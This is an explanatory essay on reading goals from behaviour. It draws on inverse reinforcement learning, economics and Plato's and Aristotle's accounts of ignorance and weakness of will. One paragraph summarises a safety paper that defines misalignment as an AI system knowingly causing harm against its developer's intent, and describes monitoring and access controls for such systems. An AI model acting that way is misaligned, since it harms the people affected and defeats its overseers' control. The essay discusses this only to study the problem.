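# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour: false beliefs, bad objectives and the limits of inverse reinforcement learning

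## What must an observer assume to read an agent's goals from its actions?

People explain one another's behaviour by what they suppose the other person wants and believes. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry morning presumably wants to stay dry and expects rain. Two research fields study the formal problem of working out, from a record of what an agent did, what it was trying to bring about. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, an animal, a firm or an AI system. Economists study the problem as dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists study it as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they began independently and arrived at similar mathematics. Both fields also face the difficulty that quite different combinations of wants and beliefs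 can produce identical behaviour, which matters most when an agent has done harm.

A nurse gives a patient a white powder, and the patient dies because the powder was poison. She may have thought the powder was medicine, in which case she meant well but held a false belief. She may have known it was poison and wanted the patient dead, in which case her objective was bad. Or she may have known which jar held the poison and wanted the patient to recover, but reached for the wrong jar because she was tired, hurried or working from habit. In that case her beliefs and objective were sound, and the fault lay in her planner, the process that turns an objective and beliefs into behaviour, including any errors it makes.

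The faulty planner is an ordinary explanation for errors on hospital wards. For *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* (2018), Keers, Plácido and colleagues interviewed 20 nurses and student nurses in the north-west of England about 26 medication errors, none of which harmed a patient. They classed 16 of the errors as slips or lapses, where the nurse had a sound plan but carried it out wrongly, and five as mistakes, where the plan itself was flawed. One experienced nurse gave a patient co-codamol although his prescription had just changed to codeine. She had seen the new prescription, but she was busy and he had been on co-codamol since he arrived. A newly qualified nurse gave a dose too early because she thought the daily limit started afresh each day, when it ran from the time of the dose. Only the second error came from a false belief, but a bystander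 would have seen much the same thing in both cases, a nurse handing over a medicine that the patient should not have had just then.

Keers and colleagues interviewed nurses partly for this reason, since earlier studies had observed them at work and could not capture their intentions. But a nurse who had meant to hurt someone would be unlikely to come forward to discuss it, so the figures are weak evidence of how rare bad objectives are.

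### Blame, remedy and the next act

Most people blame the nurse who wanted the death far more than the nurse who mistook the jar. A review of research on moral judgement, *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, describes an experiment in which Buon, Jacob, Loissel and Dupoux asked adults to judge agents who had caused harm by accident or on purpose. The adults gave more weight to the agent's intention than to the agent's causal role, and they excused the agent who had meant no harm. The excuse may be only partial. In the experiment that *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports, participants judged accidental harm more permissible than intentional harm, but a bad outcome also counted against the agent. (The participants were adolescents, some of them institutionalized, so the size of the effect may not carry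 over to adults.)

The three cases also call for different remedies. The hospital can inform the mistaken nurse or label the jar. A label won't stop a nurse who wants the patient dead, so the hospital would have to change what she wants or, more realistically, keep her away from the medicines. The nurse who blundered needs training or fewer interruptions. Aronson (2016), in *When I use a word . . . MARKing and preventing medication errors*, argues that knowing whether an error arose from memory, action, rules or knowledge gives a hospital some idea of how to prevent the next one.

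*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the harms that AI systems might do on the same principle. A harm is misalignment if the system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and a mistake if the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm. For example, a system running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. For mistakes, the paper recommends ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment. For misalignment, it recommends better oversight during training, backed by monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider. The paper notes that the categories overlap, and it counts a harm as misalignment even when training has taught the system to believe sincerely that the harmful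 action is good. This is reasonable given the paper's purpose, because more information about transmission lines would not correct such a system.

The explanations also lead to different forecasts. If someone now labels the poison correctly, the mistaken nurse will switch to the other jar, while the nurse who wants the patient dead will still use the poison. The nurse who blundered will usually pick the right jar but will slip again on some other busy night. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) argue in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an objective that merely reproduces an agent's behaviour in its present surroundings is not enough to predict what the agent will do once those surroundings change. For that, the observer needs the agent's actual objective.

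Economists face this problem whenever a government considers a policy without precedent. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past sales could not show how drivers would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred what Danish consumers wanted from how they owned and traded cars under the existing tax, then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. Errors in the inferred preferences would carry over into the forecast.

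### States, actions and values

Both fields describe the problem using a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. A state, *s*, is the situation at one moment, such as how ill the patient is and which jars are on the shelf. An action, *a*, is something the agent can do in that state, for example giving a spoonful from the left-hand jar. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

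The reward function, R(s, a), represents the agent's objective by assigning a number to each action in each state. The reward need not involve payment or pleasure. If a nurse wants her patient dead, her reward function has high values in states where the patient is dead. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1.

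A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It is the complete description of the agent's behaviour. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that an agent following the policy can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards discounted:

V(s) = expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s

The value of an action, which the literature calls Q, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, averaged over the possible next states:

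Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over every next state s′

In every state, an agent that plans perfectly takes an action with the highest Q. Its choices therefore reflect Q, and an observer who wants to know R has to separate R from everything else that goes into Q.

Suppose an agent can either gamble, receiving 2 now and moving with equal chances to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, or take a sure payment of 5 now with nothing to follow. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gamble has a Q-value of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, against 5 for the sure payment, so a perfect planner gambles. If an observer sees the agent take the sure payment, at least four explanations fit. The agent may be impatient, since with a discount factor of 0.5 the gamble is worth only 4.5. It may be pessimistic and believe that the good state follows one time in five, which lowers the gamble's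 value to 3.8. It may care less about the gamble's immediate payment, and if it gives that payment no value, the gamble is again worth 4.5. Or it may have the same goals, beliefs and discount factor as the perfect planner but have chosen badly.

### One observed quantity and three hidden ones

A single line covers all of these cases:

policy = planner(objective, beliefs)

The objective includes the reward function and, here, the discount factor, since both concern what the agent cares about. The beliefs include the transition probabilities the agent assumes, which may differ from the true ones. For example, a nurse who mistakes poison for medicine is wrong about what giving the powder will do.

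The term "planner" comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). Their planner takes a reward function as its only input and outputs a policy, and its flaws include false beliefs, forgetfulness and limited foresight. This simple version suits their argument, but it would group the nurse who misread the jar with the nurse who knew the right jar and grabbed the wrong one. Treating beliefs as a separate input distinguishes the two cases but adds another unknown.

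The observer sees only the left-hand side of the line and wants to infer all three terms on the right. Rawat and Rust show that this is too much to infer even if the observer already knows the planner. They assume that the agent maximises its expected reward, treat the policy as a function of the discount factor, the reward function and the beliefs, and ask whether an observer can invert that function. Without further restrictions the observer cannot, because there are more unknowns than equations. In a problem with three states and two actions, the policy supplies three numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. By Rawat and Rust's count, the discount factor, rewards and beliefs behind it come to 22 numbers (a few less given that probabilities must sum to one). An observer who is also unsure of the planner has even more unknowns.

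A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, and partially identified if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of candidates. For example, x and y are partially identified if we know only that x + y = 10. The values 3 and 7 fit, as do 4 and 6, but 9 and 9 do not. Measuring the sum again, even more precisely, will not narrow the candidates further. Learning something different, such as that x − y = 4, would leave only x = 7 and y = 3. Simply assuming that x is 2 also gives a definite answer for y, but if the assumption is false, no measurement of the sum will show it.

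This problem is separate from a shortage of data. Cao and colleagues split the observer's work into two stages. In the first, the observer estimates the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. If every state keeps recurring, these estimates approach the true probabilities as the record grows. In the second, the observer infers the reward function from the policy. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help here, because even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't determine the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so it would learn nothing from watching more actions.

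A hospital that films the nurse for a year, with the same jars on the same shelf, will learn how often she reaches for the poison. If she does so once in a thousand times, most people would call it a slip. They would probably be right, but they would be assuming that slips are occasional and murderers persistent, which the film alone can't show.

Every method in use relies on assumptions that don't come from the behaviour itself. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) calls the assumption about how preferences produce behaviour the behavioural model, and reports that most IRL algorithms use one of three. They assume that the agent always takes a best action (optimality), that it takes better actions more often than worse ones (Boltzmann rationality), or that it pursues reward while keeping its choices as random as it can (causal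 entropy maximisation). All three assume that the agent does roughly what best satisfies its own preferences, and Skalse and Abate expect that assumption to be wrong, to some degree, in most real situations.

Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate from what followed each action. Occasionally, an observer can instead assume the objective and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server wants to win the game, set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and inferred what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances. The researchers also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. Few activities outside sport have an objective that an observer can specify so confidently.

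An observer who assumes that the nurse plans well and that her beliefs are true must conclude that she wanted the patient dead. If the observer instead assumes that she plans well and that nurses want their patients to live, he will conclude that she was mistaken about the jar.

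## Why did Socrates hold that nobody does wrong willingly?

Socrates held that all people want what is good for them and do whatever they think will bring it. In terms of policy = planner(objective, beliefs), everyone on this view has the same objective and the same planner, so only their beliefs can differ. If someone acts badly, the cause must then be a false belief.

Socrates wrote nothing. The arguments come from dialogues by his follower Plato, in which Socrates questions other people and usually claims to know nothing himself. A Columbia dissertation, *The "Socratic" Paradoxes in Plato's "Hippias Minor" and "Protagoras"* (1982), calls it odd to credit him with doctrines at all, given that claim. It is safest to attribute the arguments to Plato's character rather than to the historical Socrates.

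### Wanting what is bad for oneself

In Plato's *Meno*, in Lamb's translation (1924), a visitor named Meno defines virtue as desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates replies that the desire cannot mark out good people, because everybody has it. Meno disagrees. Some people desire bad things, he says, and some of those know that the things are bad. Socrates answers him roughly as follows:

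1. Anyone who desires a bad thing either thinks that it will benefit him or knows that it will harm him.
2. If he thinks that it will benefit him, he does not know that it is bad, and what he desires is the good he supposes it to be.
3. If he knows that it will harm him, he knows that it will make him miserable to the extent that it harms him.
4. Nobody wants to be miserable.
5. So nobody desires bad things knowing them to be bad.

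Lamb translates the Greek word *kakon* as "evil", which makes the conclusion sound plainly false. Rachel Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, calls that translation very misleading, because "good" and "bad" here mean good and bad for the person who gets the thing. Meno's own examples of goods are health, wealth and public office. So a burglar who wants a stranger's silver is not a counterexample, because he thinks the silver will do him good.

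The move from step 4 to step 5 is less secure. A smoker may want a cigarette without wanting lung disease, even when he knows that smoking causes it. Barney raises this objection and observes that "if you don't want the effect, you don't want the cause" looks more like a rule about what it is sensible to want than a description of what people do want. Plato could answer the objection if every desire served a single overriding desire for happiness, but Barney finds no sign of that in the passage, where people just respond to things that attract them.

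She therefore takes the claim in a weaker sense, that people desire a thing only after finding it valuable in some way, such as pleasant or liberating. Even Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who makes evil his good, fits this version. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that he values his liberty in refusing to submit. But if an observer can always find some apparent good behind an act, the claim may mean only that people want what they want. Barney answers that Plato is making a claim about causes. On his view people want things because they first think them good, whereas Thomas Hobbes held that people call things good because they want them. A person's choices alone would look the same under both theories.

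Step 2 also depends on how a desire is described. Barney credits Gerasimos Santas with the example of a diner who wants pepper but reaches for the salt. Pepper is the intended object of his desire and salt is the actual object. Socrates always describes a desire by its intended object, so he would say the diner wants pepper, not salt. Barney points out that Socrates gives no reason for this, and that ordinary speech allows both descriptions. Oedipus wanted to marry Queen Jocasta and had no wish to marry his mother, but Jocasta was his mother, and it is sometimes informative to say that he wanted to marry his mother. A camera on a hospital ward records only the actual object, the jar in the nurse's hand, while an inquiry would be trying to find out the intended one.

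### Mistaking the size of a distant pain

Most people think they know a kind of case that Socrates has ruled out. In Plato's *Protagoras*, in Lamb's translation (1924), Socrates describes the common opinion that knowledge is like a slave whom anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. A man knows what is best, people say, and fails to do it because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates tries to show that nobody who takes pleasure to be the only good can describe the experience in this way:

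1. Pleasure is good and pain is bad, and nothing else is good or bad in itself. Overindulgence in food and drink is bad only because disease and poverty follow, and surgery is good only because health follows.
2. The man in question does something bad, knowing that it is bad, because pleasure overcomes him.
3. Since "pleasure" and "good" name the same thing, he does something bad, knowing that it is bad, because good overcomes him.
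4. The good must have been smaller than the bad that came with it, or he would have made no mistake.
5. So he accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, and he can only have done so because he misjudged the amounts.

Socrates argues, against the objection that timing matters, that a pleasure now and a pain later can differ only in how much pleasure or pain they contain. He says a competent judge weighs near and distant things on the same scales. People go wrong because a near pleasure looks bigger than it is, just as a near object looks bigger than a distant one. Socrates says an art of measurement would correct for this appearance and save our lives. Plato describes what people call being overcome by pleasure as "ignorance in the highest degree".

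Suppose that an evening's drinking brings 5 units of pleasure now and 8 units of pain tomorrow. Weighed correctly, the evening is worth 5 − 8 = −3, so a man who wants pleasure should stay at home. If he goes out, Socrates would say that he saw tomorrow's pain at half its true size, so the evening seemed to be worth 5 − 4 = 1. An economist would more likely say that the man has a discount factor of 0.5, meaning he knows the pain will be 8 but cares half as much about it because it comes tomorrow. Both accounts give the same sum and explain the same behaviour, but Socrates attributes it to a false belief, while the economist attributes it to a preference for the present, which need not be a fault. To decide between them, somebody would have to teach the man to measure future pain correctly and see whether he then stayed at home.

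In step 5, Socrates assumes much of what he needed to prove. The earlier steps show that the man made a bad bargain. Most people would agree, but add that he knew it was bad when he made it. Socrates rules this out only by getting the sophists, the professional teachers in his audience, to agree that nobody who knows or thinks a better course is open to him will carry on with a worse one. Aristotle later said that this claim contradicts plain experience of akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement of what is best.

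Scholars also dispute whether Socrates accepts step 1, the hedonist premise that pleasure is the good. He introduces it himself and presses it on Protagoras, who would rather say that some pleasant things are not good. At the end he asks the sophists to agree that the pleasant is good. But he argues throughout on behalf of "most people", and he repeatedly invites them to name some other good if they can. He also rejects the premise in Plato's *Gorgias*. According to Benjamin Jowett's introduction to that dialogue, the argument is that pleasure cannot be the same as good, because pleasure and pain occur together and because bad people sometimes enjoy themselves as much as good people do. Josh Wilburn attributes the hedonism in the *Protagoras* to the many and to Protagoras.

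If Wilburn is right, Socrates has shown only that hedonists cannot consistently talk of being overcome by pleasure. Someone who thinks that honour is good in its own right can reject step 3 and still talk that way. The art of measurement is also in doubt, since it needs a single scale for weighing everything, and honour and pleasure may not share one. The wider claim that nobody knowingly chooses the worse is less vulnerable, because Socrates argues for it in the *Meno* without mentioning hedonism. Barney adds that the sophists accept the wider claim without objection, whereas hedonism had needed a long defence.

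Plato's Socrates then uses the claim to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Brave men are willing to go to war and cowards are not. Since nobody goes towards what he considers dreadful if he can avoid it, the brave man and the coward must disagree about what is dreadful. Socrates argues that the coward is wrong, because going to war is honourable and therefore good, and concludes that cowardice is ignorance. Protagoras nods very reluctantly and then stops answering. He had reason to hesitate, because the inference works only if both men have the same objective. If their objectives can differ, an observer could say that the coward understands the danger and the honour but cares more about staying alive.

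### What the tyrant wants

In Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's translation, 1925), Socrates tells the rhetorician Polus that orators and tyrants do what they think best but not what they wish. Polus calls this monstrous. He admires orators because, like tyrants, they can have anyone they want killed, exiled or stripped of his property.

A patient who drinks a nasty medicine wants to be healthy, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants wealth. Socrates generalises from such cases that when people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the other thing. Acts such as sailing or banishing someone are neither good nor bad in themselves, and people do them for the sake of something good. A tyrant therefore wants to banish his enemy only if that is good for him. If it turns out to be bad for him, he has done what he thought best without doing what he wanted. Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and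 Coherent Desire*, stress that this conclusion is conditional, because the argument shows that a tyrant can fail to do what he wants but does not yet show how often tyrants do fail.

Barney finds an ambiguity in the middle of the argument. Archelaus, the murderous ruler of Macedon whom Polus holds up as a happy man, would readily agree that if killing his enemies does him no good, he does not want to kill them. He would mean that he would drop the plan if he came to think it useless. Socrates needs him to mean that if the killing will in fact harm him, he does not want it even now, whatever he thinks. The claim that people want what seems good to them has become the claim that they want only what really is good. Taken literally, this leaves no desire to explain why Archelaus had his enemies killed, so "thinking it best" has to move him to act, as a desire normally would.

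Several modern scholars have tried to give Socrates a better argument. One proposal, which Barney says draws on Terry Penner's work, is that people have a single standing desire for the good, whatever that turns out to be. On this view, Archelaus kills because he believes that killing will satisfy this desire. He and Socrates have the same objective and differ only in their beliefs. Barney doubts that human desire is so uniform. A visitor to Chinatown may want to eat at the best restaurant there, whichever it is, but she recognises that this is a special kind of want, unlike wanting noodles. Brown and Shaw raise a different objection. Penner defines what an agent wants by reference to what is really good for the agent. If he defines what the agent thinks best in the same way, tyrants do neither what they want nor what they think best. If he does not, he needs to explain why he treats the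 two differently.

According to Barney, Heda Segvic compares wanting with perception. Both are successful contact with the world, so a person wants something, in this special sense, only if they know that it is good. On this reading, Archelaus wants none of his murders, because he does not know that they are good. This makes Socrates consistent but gives "want" a technical meaning, and Barney objects that Plato seems to be stating a law about human motivation in general.

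For Brown and Shaw, a person wants whatever would seem best to him if he made all his existing beliefs and desires consistent. Socrates finds this out by questioning people. Everyone he has questioned admits to wanting a good life, and those who praise injustice end up contradicting themselves, so he expects the same of tyrants he has never met, such as Archelaus. Brown and Shaw accept that a future conversation could prove him wrong. On this reading, his evidence comes from what people say under cross-examination, and observing Archelaus's behaviour could not provide it.

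Barney herself reads the claim more modestly. On her view, someone who pursues what seems good to him is trying to get what really is good, and he can fail by his own standards. She concedes that critics may find this too tame, because Archelaus then does, in one sense, just what he wants. But his desires can still explain his murders, which is a considerable advantage over the alternatives. Her reading seems the best of these for anyone who wants to use the theory to understand behaviour.

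### From harming oneself to harming others

None of this yet shows that injustice is always unwilling. Brickhouse and Smith (2010), in *The "prudential paradox"*, separate two claims. The prudential paradox is that nobody acts against his knowledge of what is best for him, or even against his overall belief about it at the time. The moral paradox is that nobody voluntarily does what is unjust. Including belief makes the prudential claim much stronger, because even a person with a correct opinion but no knowledge would then never give in to temptation.

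Santas drew the distinction in *The Socratic Paradoxes* (1964). Before that, according to Brickhouse and Smith (2011), in *Is the Prudential Paradox in the Meno?*, scholars tended to treat the two claims as one, and few took Socrates' psychology very seriously. He seemed to be saying that people no more want injustice than they want to be ill, when some people are obviously eager to do injustice if they can get away with it. With the claims apart, the moral one needs an argument of its own:

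1. Nobody willingly does what is worse for himself.
2. Doing injustice is always worse for the person who does it.
3. So nobody willingly does injustice.

This argument can account for an eager thief. He may know that theft is unjust and still look forward to it, but if Socrates is right, he does not know that it will leave him worse off than honesty would.

The argument now depends almost entirely on premise 2, which Polus denies. Socrates defends it later in the *Gorgias*. Polus admits that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it, and that whatever is more shameful must be either more painful or more harmful. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it, so Socrates concludes that it is more harmful. Polus could have asked who suffers the harm. Injustice might be shameful because it harms victims and the city, in which case the tyrant could still be better off.

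In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates uses a weaker version of the premise at his trial. His accuser Meletus says that he corrupts the young on purpose. Socrates replies that bad people harm those around them, so a man who makes his companions bad can expect them to harm him, and nobody wants to be harmed. Either he does not corrupt the young or he does so unwillingly. If he does it unwillingly, Meletus should have taken him aside and taught him, because the courts exist for people who need punishment. The argument depends on the companions being able to harm him, so it does not apply to a swindler who leaves town before his victims can do so. It also needs a sense of "unwillingly" broad enough to cover a man who corrupts his friends deliberately but fails to foresee what they will do to him.

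Plato does not always treat teaching as enough for people who do wrong out of ignorance. Barney notes that in the *Gorgias* wrongdoers are punished after death even though they acted unwillingly. She concludes that "unwilling" cannot mean "not responsible" in that dialogue, and that such people deserve pity and re-education as well as punishment. Brown and Shaw recount that Socrates also argues there that an unjust man is better off if he is punished than if he escapes punishment, so a judge who accepted this could sentence the man for his own good.

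### The archer who misses on purpose

If wrongdoing is a failure of knowledge, someone who does wrong knowingly ought to be more accomplished than someone who does it unknowingly. Plato explores this idea in *Hippias Minor* (Fowler's translation, 1926). The sophist Hippias says that Achilles is a better man than Odysseus because Achilles speaks falsely only against his will, and he points out that the law is harsher on deliberate offenders. Socrates responds that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who cannot help it, and that an archer who misses on purpose is better than one who misses by accident. Likewise, a doctor who harms a patient's body on purpose knows more medicine than one who does so by mistake. Socrates then argues that justice is also a power, a kind of knowledge, or both, so the man who does injustice on purpose, "if there be such a man", must be the good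 man. Hippias cannot agree, and Socrates says that he cannot accept his own conclusion either.

Many readers try to avoid the conclusion by pointing to the words "if there be such a man". According to *The Sage and the Sophist*, Michael O'Brien took them as an allusion to the doctrine that no man errs voluntarily. If nobody does injustice on purpose, the conclusion describes nobody. Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, likewise holds that the dialogue is consistent with Socrates' other views, since the just man refuses to do injustice because he has no desire to. This explains why justice differs from archery. An archer may have a good reason to miss, such as letting a child win, but if injustice always harms the person who does it, nobody could have a good reason to be unjust. The solution therefore depends on premise 2. One could instead deny that justice is a skill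 or a kind of knowledge, but then a man might know what is just and still lack justice, and ignorance would no longer explain every wrong.

Earlier in the same dialogue Socrates describes a way to tell deliberate errors from ignorant ones. If two people want to give a false answer for the product of three and seven hundred, the one who cannot do arithmetic may give the true answer by accident, but the expert can answer falsely every time. By the same reasoning, a candidate who gets all 50 questions wrong in a true-or-false test very probably knows the answers, because guessing would produce that score about once in a million billion attempts. But someone with a settled false belief is just as consistent. A nurse who is sure that the left-hand jar holds the medicine will give the poison in it every time, and so will a nurse who knows that it is poison and wants the patient dead.

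### What the nurse does not know

Socrates has to show that all three of the nurses who might have given the poison acted from ignorance. The nurse who thought it was medicine fits his account easily, because she didn't know what was in the jar. The tired nurse who knew the jars but grabbed the wrong one fits less well. Socrates could say that when she acted, she mistook one jar for the other. But she could have identified both correctly a minute earlier, so she had nothing to learn about them.

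The nurse who wants her patient dead knows which jar is which and what the powder does. Suppose she is after an inheritance. Socrates would say that she wants her own good, as everyone does, and believes the money is worth a murder. This is an evaluative belief, a belief about what is good or worth doing. He thinks it is false because the injustice will harm her more than the money can benefit her. Correcting it would be much harder than labelling a jar. Barney says such errors may form a network of mistakes about value, involving deep confusion and poor self-knowledge, and she expects the person who holds them to resist correction strongly.

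Socrates can therefore describe every bad objective as a false belief. On his account both nurses are ignorant, but the hospital still has to distinguish the one who is wrong about what is in the jar from the one who commits murder because she is wrong about what is good.

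## Can an agent know the better course and still take the worse?

Socrates could attribute every wrong act to ignorance only because he denied that anyone takes one course while believing that a better one is open to him. Most people think they have done this, and philosophers call it akrasia, or weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) recounts Michael Bratman's example of Sam, a depressed man who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early the next day with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can have thought it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

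If Sam is right about himself, his behaviour does not show what he thinks best. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century philosopher who sided with Socrates, held that behaviour always shows this, as long as the person can act otherwise. He argued that when I judge that I ought to do something, I am answering the question "What shall I do?", and that the only real answer is a command to myself. If I sincerely accept that command, I carry it out if I can. On this view, either Sam cannot stop, as Hare thought Medea could not resist her emotions, or by "best" he means only what other people would call best.

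Both happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin imagined himself at a college dinner where the ice cream has been cut into one portion for each guest. He takes two, and may well be going against his own principles, but he does not lose control or wolf the ice cream down.

### Leontius and the corpses

In Plato's *Republic* (Shorey's translation, 1930–37), Socrates puts forward a different theory, in which the soul has parts that can pull against each other. He starts from thirst, which he says is a desire for drink and not for good drink. In the *Meno*, by contrast, he had said that people desire only what they take to be good. He then argues as follows:

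1. One thing cannot, with the same part of itself, act in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time. An archer seems to push and pull his bow at once, but one hand pushes while the other pulls.
2. Some people are thirsty and refuse to drink.
3. So something in them urges them to drink, and something different holds them back.

Socrates calls these two parts appetite and reason. To show that anger is a third part, he tells a story about Leontius, who was walking up from the port of Athens when he noticed dead bodies at the place of execution. Leontius wanted to look but was also repelled. He resisted for a while and covered his head, but the desire overpowered him. He ran up to the corpses with his eyes wide open and told his eyes, "There, ye wretches, take your fill of the fine spectacle!" Socrates takes Leontius's anger to be supporting reason against desire. His companion Glaucon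 points out that anger cannot be reason either, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

Leontius is a better example of akrasia than the thirsty man who refuses a drink, because the thirsty man does what his reason tells him. Leontius cursed his eyes as he let them look. That would be odd if he had changed his mind as he ran and briefly thought the sight worth seeing, as someone who held the earlier theory could claim. The curse and the covered head are the evidence of a conflict, and an observer who saw only the run would conclude that Leontius liked looking at corpses.

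There are two ways to fit a divided soul into policy = planner(objective, beliefs). If Leontius's objective is whatever his reason approves, his appetite is a fault in the planner, because it makes him act against his objective. If the wish to see corpses is part of his objective, he had two competing aims and acted on the stronger one, which need not be a fault. Plato takes the first view because he thinks reason is wise and ought to rule the other parts, but an observer can't learn which part ought to rule by watching which one wins.

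### Aristotle's sweet food

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that before passion takes hold, the akratic man plainly does not think he ought to act as he later does. To explain what happens to him, Aristotle distinguishes having knowledge from using it. A sleeping man may know his multiplication tables, but he isn't using that knowledge. Aristotle thinks it would be strange for someone to act against knowledge he is using, but not against knowledge he merely has.

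To act on a general rule, a person also has to recognise that the case in front of him falls under it. If a man believes that everything sweet ought to be tasted, and sees that this is sweet, then he must taste it at once unless something prevents him. The akratic man's thinking is more complicated:

1. He holds a general opinion that forbids him to taste.
2. He also holds that everything sweet is pleasant.
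3. He sees that this is sweet, and this thought is active in him.
4. He has an appetite for it, and appetite can move the body.
5. So he tastes it.

The opinions in steps 2 and 3 do not contradict the rule in step 1. The food can be both pleasant and forbidden, and only his appetite opposes the rule. But to obey it, the man would need to use his knowledge that this particular food is one he should avoid. In Aristotle's view, passion has either removed that knowledge or left him able only to repeat the words, as a drunk man can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. (Animals cannot be akratic, he adds, because they have no general judgements to act against.)

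This brings Aristotle back close to Socrates. Passion overcomes only the man's perception of the case in hand, not his knowledge of the general rule, so Aristotle concedes that the position Socrates wanted "actually seems to result". The akratic man is briefly ignorant and then recovers, much as a drunk man sobers up.

Aristotle's account works well for a man who finishes a packet of biscuits without thinking about his diet. Sam is harder to explain, because he mentions both the rule and that he is breaking it. Aristotle would answer that Sam's words prove nothing, since people overcome by passion recite words like actors. That may be true of some drinkers, but this reply lets Aristotle dismiss whatever an akratic person says against his theory.

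Aristotle separates the akratic man from the self-indulgent man, who thinks that one should always pursue the pleasure at hand. Both overeat, but only the self-indulgent man does so on principle. Aristotle lists as a puzzle that the self-indulgent man seems easier to cure, because someone could argue him out of his opinion. The akratic man already has the right opinion, and Aristotle applies to him the proverb, "when water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?" Later in the book he concludes that the akratic man is easier to cure, because he regrets what he has done and the self-indulgent man does not.

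### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson's essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) reopened the subject for modern philosophers. Davidson found three principles almost impossible to deny:

1. If someone wants to do A more than B, and thinks he is free to do either, he will do A if he intentionally does one of them.
2. If someone judges that A is better than B, he wants to do A more than B.
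3. People sometimes intentionally do B although they think A is open to them and judge that A would be better, all things considered.

Together, the first two principles seem to imply that nobody acts against his own judgement, but the third is that people do. Davidson kept all three by arguing that the judgement in the third principle differs from the one in the second. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Hercule Poirot may think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard, but want more evidence before concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, "given everything I have considered, abstaining is better" is a conditional judgement, while "abstaining is better" is unconditional. The second principle applies only to unconditional judgements, so a person can judge against drinking, all things considered, and still want the drink more.

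Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate Davidson's account of akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, with a man eating cake. He judges that leaving the cake would be best, all things considered, but that eating it would be best considering only how delicious it is. He bases his unconditional conclusion on the second judgement and eats. He hasn't contradicted himself, but he has broken what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that people should do whatever they judge best on all the relevant reasons available to them. Davidson says that such a person has a reason for eating the cake but no reason for eating it when he believes that leaving it would be better.

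Sam is a problem for this solution, because he seems to have reached the unconditional judgement that abstaining is better. Davidson has to say that Sam did not reach that judgement and in fact concluded that drinking is better. Tenenbaum reports that many philosophers reject this description of akratic people. Davidson's account, like Socrates', implies that nobody acts against his final judgement.

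The obvious alternative is to give up the second principle. Alfred Mele argues that the strength of a desire can be out of proportion to the value a person places on its object, for instance when a reward is close at hand, so Sam can mean what he says. Critics reply that if a desire moves someone against her own judgment, her action looks more like compulsion than free choice. They also object that if judging something best had no special connection with doing it, akrasia would be no more puzzling than noticing the roundest stone on a beach and picking up a different one. A weaker principle, that people usually, but not always, want most what they judge best, would answer the second objection. It would make Sam's case possible while still giving his friend reason to be surprised.

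### A fault in the planner

The man who goes out drinking gets 5 units of pleasure now and 8 units of pain tomorrow. Socrates would blame a false belief about the size of the pain, and an economist might point to a preference for the present. Mele's account allows a third explanation, in which the drinker knows the pain will be 8, cares about it fully and correctly values the evening at −3, but goes out because the near pleasure moves him more than he thinks it should. His beliefs are true and his objective is sound, so the fault lies in his planner. A lesson in measuring future pain would not help him, because he already measures it correctly, but leaving his wallet with a friend might.

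Akrasia also differs from the slip of the tired nurse, who knew which jar was right but picked up the poison without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* gives a similar example of a parent who has decided not to turn on the light in a baby's room, then sneezes and hits the switch. An akratic nurse would think, as she reached for the jar, that she ought to check the label, but skip the check because she wanted to sit down.

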